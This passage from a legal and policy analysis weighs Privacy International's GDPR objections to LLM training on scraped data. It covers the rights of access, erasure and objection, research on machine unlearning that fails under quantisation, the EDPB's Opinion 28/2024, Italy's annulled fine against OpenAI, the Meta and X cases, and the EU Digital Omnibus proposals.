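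The ICO accepts that Article 11 can apply but warns developers not to use it so broadly that it undermines people's rights. Developers must assess each case, tell the person if they cannot identify them, and make it easy to provide more details. The man could supply the forum's address and the date and text of his post. If the developer still has its training data, it can search for that text. Section 78 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now requires only a reasonable and proportionate search, which the law firm Mills & Reeve considers little different from the ICO's earlier guidance. Searching for a known sentence should usually meet that standard. Someone who can give only a common name will have much more trouble.

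PI argues more convincingly against the claim that models contain nothing about individuals than against the claim that developers cannot find people in the data. A chatbot's statement about somebody may come from memorized training data, a live web search or a guess, and in each case the statement doesn't show the developer where that person appears in the training set.

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) presents a way to test what a model itself has learned about a person. The test uses more than 5,000 statements covering 243 types of fact, and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to false alternatives across several phrasings. Staufer applied it to 200 people and 15 models with between 410 million and 70 billion weights. Memorisation rose with the size of the model and the person's presence on the web. This supports PI's argument in the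 case of prominent people, but suggests that a model would retain much less from a single forum post. The method also starts from facts the tester already knows, so it can check whether a model associates the man with Crohn's disease but cannot give him a full copy of what the model holds about him.

### Erasure and correction

To train an LLM, a developer has it predict passages of text and adjusts its weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. Any effect one person's post had is spread across weights that millions of other texts also shaped, and the post has no entry of its own in the model. Deleting the post from the dataset after training therefore does not change the model.

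The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the post. The expense of retraining helped persuade the ICO to rule out consent. Removing one post costs almost as much as removing many, because the developer has to repeat the whole training run either way. A developer could save up requests and apply them when it trains its next model, but the current model would not change.

Developers told the ICO that they should handle erasure and correction with output filters, which block certain answers without changing the model. PI considers filters inherently unreliable because they cannot cover every case and people keep finding ways around them. CIPL calls them effective, but its own example shows that they can be crude. When one John Smith objects, some companies block answers about every John Smith so that they don't have to find out which one complained. The model's answers then leave out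 the other John Smiths too, although they never asked for this.

The ICO sided mainly with PI on this point. It said filters may not be enough because they leave the data in the model, and that developers need a way to carry out requests on the model itself if it contains personal data. A filter may still prevent most of the harm the man fears, since few people would try to get around it to learn about his illness, but it would not erase his data, as he asked.

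However, he does not have an absolute right to erasure. The ICO says a developer relying on legitimate interests can refuse if it has an overriding reason to keep using the data. It cannot use that reason to refuse a correction when the person can prove the data is wrong. So if the chatbot falsely said the man had bowel cancer, the developer would have to act. A filter could block the false statement, but it would not by itself make the model produce the true one.

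The EDPB asks for more when the data is sensitive, as it is here. A developer that collected such data incidentally and wants leniency under Article 9 should delete it from the dataset on a plausible request, block it in the model's output, and consider unlearning in the longer term.

### Does machine unlearning work?

Machine unlearning is meant to avoid a full retraining. In a typical method, the developer adjusts the finished model's weights so that it no longer reproduces a chosen set of texts, while trying to preserve its performance on everything else. In 2024, PI called such techniques untested. The responses the ICO received mainly described unlearning in theory, so they did not contradict PI. CIPL conceded that unlearning took a lot of computing and could damage a model.

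Researchers have since tested unlearning extensively, and one weakness has come up repeatedly. Developers often compress a model before release through quantisation, which rounds its weights to a small number of possible values. Unlearning usually changes each weight only a little. As *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains, the old and new values may round to the same number, and the compressed model then behaves as if the unlearning had never happened. For a model with 8 billion weights, *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) puts the changes at around a millionth and the rounding steps at about 0.00084. It cites a 2025 finding that compression to 4 bits, which leaves 16 possible values, could bring back up to 83% of the forgotten material.

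In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using three benchmarks. Compressing the model to 8 bits did not harm the unlearning, but compressing it to 4 bits restored forgotten content, even in models that had passed their checks beforehand. No method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. A regulator that tested only the uncompressed model could therefore approve an erasure that fails in the compressed version released to the public.

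Newer unlearning methods hold up better under compression. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of forgotten material at 8 or 4 bits, though the model lost some of its general ability at 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method keeps memorisation low at 4 bits, but its results are mixed on MUSE, a benchmark that tests whether a model has forgotten a set of news articles or books. Memorisation of the books stayed level or fell after compression, while the score for knowledge of the news articles' content rose by about half, from 19.37 to 28.80. In September, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reported substantially more durable forgetting on the same benchmark.

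It is therefore out of date to call these techniques "untested", but still fair to call them "unproven". The experiments measure whether a prepared collection of data has been removed from a model, usually under one kind of stress. They don't show that a developer can remove one man's illness from a commercial model while handling thousands of other people's requests, and then prove that it is gone. The EDPB wrote in July 2026 that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" with current techniques.

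CIPL asked the ICO how complete an erasure has to be. The question is reasonable because no test can rule out every trace of the data, but the ICO did not answer it in its December position. CIPL also recommends differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the model comes out almost the same whether or not any one person's data was included. That would give the man much of what unlearning is meant to provide, but the developer has to choose it before training, and it can make the model less accurate.

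### The right to object

PI wants developers to ask people before using their data, so that nobody has to act to avoid an invasive practice. The right to object in Article 21 is only an opt-out. Asking first is feasible for chats, since the developer can ask the user directly. For scraped data, it would amount to requiring consent, which both the ICO and the EDPB consider impractical at this scale.

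An opt-out is of little use to someone who does not know about the scraping, and the man could not have objected in 2021. If he objects now, the developer can leave his post out of future training, but the existing model presents the same difficulty as it does for erasure. The EDPB suggests that developers keep an opt-out list. Before any collection, people could join it by giving the details that identify them on particular sites. That would improve on current practice, though the draft offers it as one possible safeguard, not a requirement.

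CIPL argues that when someone objects, the developer should be able to weigh the model's benefits to society, including its need for representative data. The argument has some merit, because if most people with Crohn's disease opted out, chatbots might give worse answers about it. But CIPL supports it with an analogy to Article 22, which restricts automated decisions only when they have legal or similarly significant effects, and Article 21 has no such threshold. A person has to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the controller then has to justify continuing to use the data. A man who does not want a company using his medical history has an obvious reason, and one post is unlikely to be essential to the model. Article 11 disapplies some data rights but not the right to object under Article 21, so a developer cannot dismiss his objection merely by citing Article 11.

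PI also demands that developers protect personal data at least as well as copyrighted work. EU copyright law lets rights holders reserve their works from commercial text and data mining, but the people described on a page have no equivalent option, just as they have no way to block crawlers from it. PI is right to object to that difference, but equal results would be hard to achieve, because a filter can compare an answer with a song's lyrics, while a chatbot can disclose the man's illness in many different ways.

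### Deleting models and banning their distribution

Privacy International asks regulators to order the deletion of unlawfully collected datasets and the models trained on them. It also says companies should not be allowed to distribute their models, or offer services based on them, until people have adequate means to exercise their rights. Other civil society groups told the ICO that developers should retrain non-compliant models on compliant data.

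Article 58 of the GDPR lets EU regulators order the erasure of personal data and ban processing temporarily or permanently, and the ICO can impose comparable requirements through enforcement notices. An erasure order clearly covers a dataset, and it covers a model more directly if the model itself contains personal data, which the ICO says is possible. The Experian tribunal refused to order unclear or impossible steps, but that may not stop the ICO from ordering a developer to delete an entire model, which is at least clear and possible.

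Proportionality is the greater obstacle. Destroying a chatbot that millions of people use because it was trained on one man's post would be excessive when the developer could delete the post, block answers about his illness and leave him out of the next model. Large developers replace their models often enough for that last step to matter. PI's case is much stronger when a developer cannot meet anybody's requests, because the failure then affects everyone in the dataset and smaller orders would not fix it. The ICO partly supported this position in December 2024, when it warned that processing may be unlawful where developers have no effective tools for complying with requests, but it did not call for a general ban.

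A temporary ban on releasing a new model is easier to defend than the deletion of an old one. The ban takes nothing away from existing users and gives the developer a reason to build the missing tools. It also applies before release, the only time a regulator can fully control an open model, because nobody can recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

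## How far have regulators, courts and legislators accepted the case?

On 28 November 2024 PI put its case to the EDPB, which was preparing an opinion on AI models at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC is the lead EU supervisor of many large American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. *PI submission to EDPB on AI models* combines the complaints about lawful basis and individual rights from PI's two UK papers, and again rejects innovation as an excuse.

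PI's claim grew stronger over those eight months. In March it was "not convinced" that existing practice could meet the legitimate interests test. In June it said that the models breached people's rights, and by November it said that developers had trained them without an adequate legal basis. The last claim covers every major model then on sale, but whether a particular developer passed the test depends partly on internal assessments that PI could not see. The GDPR requires controllers to prove their compliance, so PI could fairly say that developers had not shown a lawful basis. Saying that they had none is a stronger claim, and the difference became important in Italy.

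### The EDPB's opinion

The EDPB adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) 19 days later, on 17 December. The opinion sets out how national authorities should assess AI models and contains no finding about any company. It covers three matters on which PI had a view.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that LLMs do not store personal data, but the EDPB later declined to adopt that as a rule. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, models trained on personal data cannot be considered anonymous in all cases, so authorities must examine each one. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain it through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used.

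That standard is demanding, and a model must meet it for every person in the data. A model that does not reproduce an obscure forum post but reliably gives a politician's date of birth would seem to fail. Staufer's finding that larger models memorise more about prominent people suggests that many commercial LLMs would fail too. The EDPB came close to PI's position on this point, but left developers free to prove that their own model is anonymous.

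PI lost the general argument over whether legitimate interests can justify training. The EDPB said they can justify both developing and deploying a model, provided the controller passes the usual test, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. One of the EDPB's examples of a legitimate interest, developing a conversational agent to assist users, is hardly more specific than the purposes PI considers too vague.

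Privacy International had more success on people's expectations. The EDPB said that public availability does not by itself mean people can expect a developer to use their data, and asked authorities to consider whether people know their data is online. It also listed measures that could tip the balance in a developer's favour, such as leaving out risky websites and letting people opt out before collection. The opinion does not analyse special category data or the compatibility of purposes, which are two of the hardest questions for developers.

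**What follows if the training was unlawful.** The EDPB distinguished three situations:

- The same company trains the model and uses it, and the model still contains personal data. Authorities must decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too.
- Another company deploys the model. It should first make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained the model lawfully. The law firm BCLP's *EDPB opinion on AI models* (2024) warns that deployers may be unable to meet their own obligations if the developer did not, and that they may lack the information to find out.
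- The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then no longer applies to the model, so the earlier breach should not affect its operation, though slides from the EDPB (2025) add that "the bar is high".

The opinion would let a developer keep an unlawfully trained model if it managed to anonymise it, whereas PI's proposed remedy is deletion. Few developers of large chatbots are likely to benefit, because the anonymity standard is so strict. An authority can still fine a developer for the unlawful training even if the model is later anonymised.

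None of this shows that PI influenced the opinion. The DPC had set the questions, and the EDPB also heard from companies and other organisations.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, opened its investigation on its own initiative after a bug in March 2023 showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. On 30 March it temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It suspended the ban on 11 April and set conditions, which included a privacy notice for people who had never used ChatGPT and a way for them to have their data corrected or erased.

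According to *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025), OpenAI said in its evidence that 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl and the rest from licensed data. It also said that it excluded sites with large volumes of personal data and used software to remove personal information.

The Garante published its decision on 20 December 2024, three days after the EDPB adopted its opinion. It fined OpenAI €15 million, equal to 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023, and ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. Some of the infringements, such as the lack of age checks, had little to do with PI's case, but two of them did:

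- OpenAI could not show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It supplied a legitimate interests assessment, but could not prove that it had settled the matter by that date.
- OpenAI's privacy policy had told neither users nor anyone else that it processed personal data to train its models. OpenAI pointed to its research papers and blog posts, and the Garante replied that the company had not explained why anybody would expect to look there.

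The second finding strongly supports PI's complaint about transparency. In the first, the Garante found only that OpenAI had not chosen and documented a legal basis for the training in time. It did not decide whether legitimate interests could justify the training, and sent that question to the DPC along with the complaint about ChatGPT's accuracy. The finding is therefore narrower than the summary in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which describes training "without an adequate legal basis", almost exactly PI's phrase.

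OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision in full. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for processing that affects people in several. The DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended by then, and that only continuing ones had to go to Ireland. The judge disagreed, holding that an authority must be competent when it adopts its final decision, so the Garante should have transferred the whole case.

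OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal. The judge accepted the first and did not examine the others, which included challenges to the findings on legal basis and transparency and to the size of the fine. The judgment therefore does not establish that OpenAI's training was lawful, but it leaves PI without a decision to cite as a precedent.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique from scholars at Grenoble's AI-Regulation Chair, argues that the ruling could leave no authority able to act against such conduct. The court did not explain how Ireland could gain jurisdiction over infringements that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. The scholars cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer without an EU establishment that about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If DeepSeek had a new EU office recognised shortly before one of them issued a fine, the court's reasoning would defeat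 that fine and the other pending cases. The concern is reasonable, but this is a first-instance judgment, and the judge assumed that the DPC would take over the proceedings.

Spanish, Polish, French and German authorities also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023. By March 2026, none had published a final decision about its launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The Garante fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in April 2025, but left the training of Luka's model to a separate inquiry.

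### Meta, X and the use of people's posts

Regulators have achieved more through negotiation than through fines. In June 2024 the DPC persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train LLMs on EU adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb had filed complaints against the plan in 11 European countries. Meta began training in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to de-identify the data and filter the models' output, as the Cross-Border Data Forum recounts. In August 2024 the DPC also went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop using the disputed data, and the case ended in September without a ruling on whether the training had been lawful. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

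In the UK, the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, complained to the ICO about Meta's plan in July 2024. Meta, which had paused the plan there too, announced in September that it would go ahead with a simpler objection form. The ICO said that it had not approved the plan, that Meta had to demonstrate compliance, and that it would monitor the results. Meta could therefore proceed without an ICO decision on whether the training was lawful.

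A German court addressed legitimate interests directly. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta before its start date of 27 May 2025. The court refused on 23 May. After a summary review, it found that Meta was pursuing a legitimate purpose, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that users' interests did not outweigh Meta's. It took into account that Meta would use only public posts, remove identifiers such as names and email addresses, and let users object or make their posts private.

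The Meta ruling is the clearest judicial rejection so far of PI's view that training on personal data at this scale cannot pass the test. It carries less weight for scraping, because Meta was using posts from its own platforms and could notify its users in the app or by email. A developer that copies a patients' forum has no such way to reach the people who posted there. The ruling therefore leaves PI's objection to invisible processing largely intact.

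The court's treatment of sensitive data is more damaging to the case against scrapers. It held that when users post about other people, the Article 9 prohibition takes effect only once the person concerned asks for the data to be removed. On that reading, a developer could train on a woman's post about her brother's Crohn's disease until he asked for its removal, even if he didn't know about the post. The court was deciding an urgent application and did not refer the point to the EU's Court of Justice, which could still reject this interpretation.

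PI brought none of these cases.

### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a category that PI had feared, "recognised legitimate interests", for which a controller need not weigh its own interests against people's rights. The category covers national security, public security and defence, emergencies, crime, the safeguarding of vulnerable people, and disclosures to bodies that need data for a public task. It does not include AI training, so a commercial developer that relies on legitimate interests still has to pass all three parts of the test.

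Ministers can add to the list by regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve. They must consider people's rights, and any addition must be necessary for one of the public objectives in Article 23 of the UK GDPR. Those objectives include the country's important economic interests, and a government could try to argue that AI development qualifies. PI's fear has not come true for generative AI, but under the Act ministers could bring it about without a new statute.

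Another provision of the Act, which could help developers sooner, defines scientific research to include privately funded and commercial work, as long as it can reasonably be described as scientific. Several data protection rules, such as those on reusing data for a new purpose, are more lenient for research. A company developing a new training method could plausibly claim to be doing research, though it would still need a lawful basis. The claim is weaker for a company preparing its next commercial chatbot.

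In June 2025 the ICO committed to preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, and in August it consulted on guidance about recognised legitimate interests. Its December 2024 positions remain the main statement of its views on scraping.

### Article 88c of the EU's Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers may settle part of the dispute. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its proposed Article 88c would amend the GDPR to state that controllers may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Controllers would still have to meet the balancing test and obtain consent where other laws require it. Developers would have to minimise the data they select, protect any data the model retains, be more transparent, and give people an unconditional right to object.

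Supporters want the provision mainly for legal certainty. The law firm Noerr, in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, welcomed it as a way to rely less on consent, which the firm considers barely workable in practice. For *Ranking* (2026), noyb examined more than 1,000 European Parliament amendments to the package's GDPR and ePrivacy provisions and graded MEPs on whether they favoured privacy or large technology companies.

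EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, opposes the provision. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* warns that it could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. The text creates no such presumption, since the controller still has to pass the balancing test. But an article that singles out AI could influence how regulators and courts weigh the interests. The EDPB's opinion already accepts this legal basis, so the article's main other addition seems to be an unconditional right to object, which would spare people from having to give reasons.

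A companion proposal, Article 9(2)(k), may matter more to PI's case because it would weaken the Article 9 objection, one of the strongest objections to indiscriminate scraping. It would allow special category data that a developer picks up incidentally to remain in AI development and operation. The developer would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead keep the data out of the model's answers.

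The member states changed their minds about Article 88c during 2026:

- **February:** The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion. They favoured the provision as long as it came with safeguards, Agence Europe (2026) reported.
- **April:** A compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, rejected the article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* took the matter to be settled.
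- **June:** Denmark objected to the deletion and said it was difficult to see any real simplification left for AI, according to the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) also argued for adopting both Article 88c and the exception for sensitive data.
- **October:** On the 21st the Council agreed a negotiating position that restored the idea as Article 88 bis.

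Under the Council's version, a company could train on personal data without consent if it had a legitimate interest, and people would have a right to object. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes the legal basis as rather shaky and reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position. Germany's known objections concerned cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote was not necessarily against AI training. The Council also kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. This helps PI, because a narrower definition could have put some training data outside the GDPR.

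Ireland's foreign minister, Helen McEntee, said the agreement would maintain "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026). noyb, in *AI* (2026), called it the "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies. The agreement is not yet law. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate a common text with the Council. Cornelißen notes in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that every line can still change.

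If the provision passes as drafted, PI could no longer argue in the EU that legitimate interests are unsuitable in principle as a legal basis for AI training. It could still argue that a particular developer failed the balancing test, and its complaints about access, correction and erasure would be unaffected.

### PI among the campaigners

Campaigners disagree more about the remedy than about the problem. EDRi wants legislators to delete the Omnibus changes that weaken the GDPR, or to add strong safeguards to them. noyb relies heavily on formal complaints. In May 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on generative AI systems built on unlawful scraping.

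In practice, Amnesty and PI are asking for much the same thing. PI wants unlawfully trained models deleted, and it believes all the main models were trained unlawfully. PI's proposed ban on distribution sounds less radical than Amnesty's demand, because a developer could end the ban by giving people the means to exercise their rights. Either organisation's demand would first require a regulator or court to find that a developer's scraping was unlawful.
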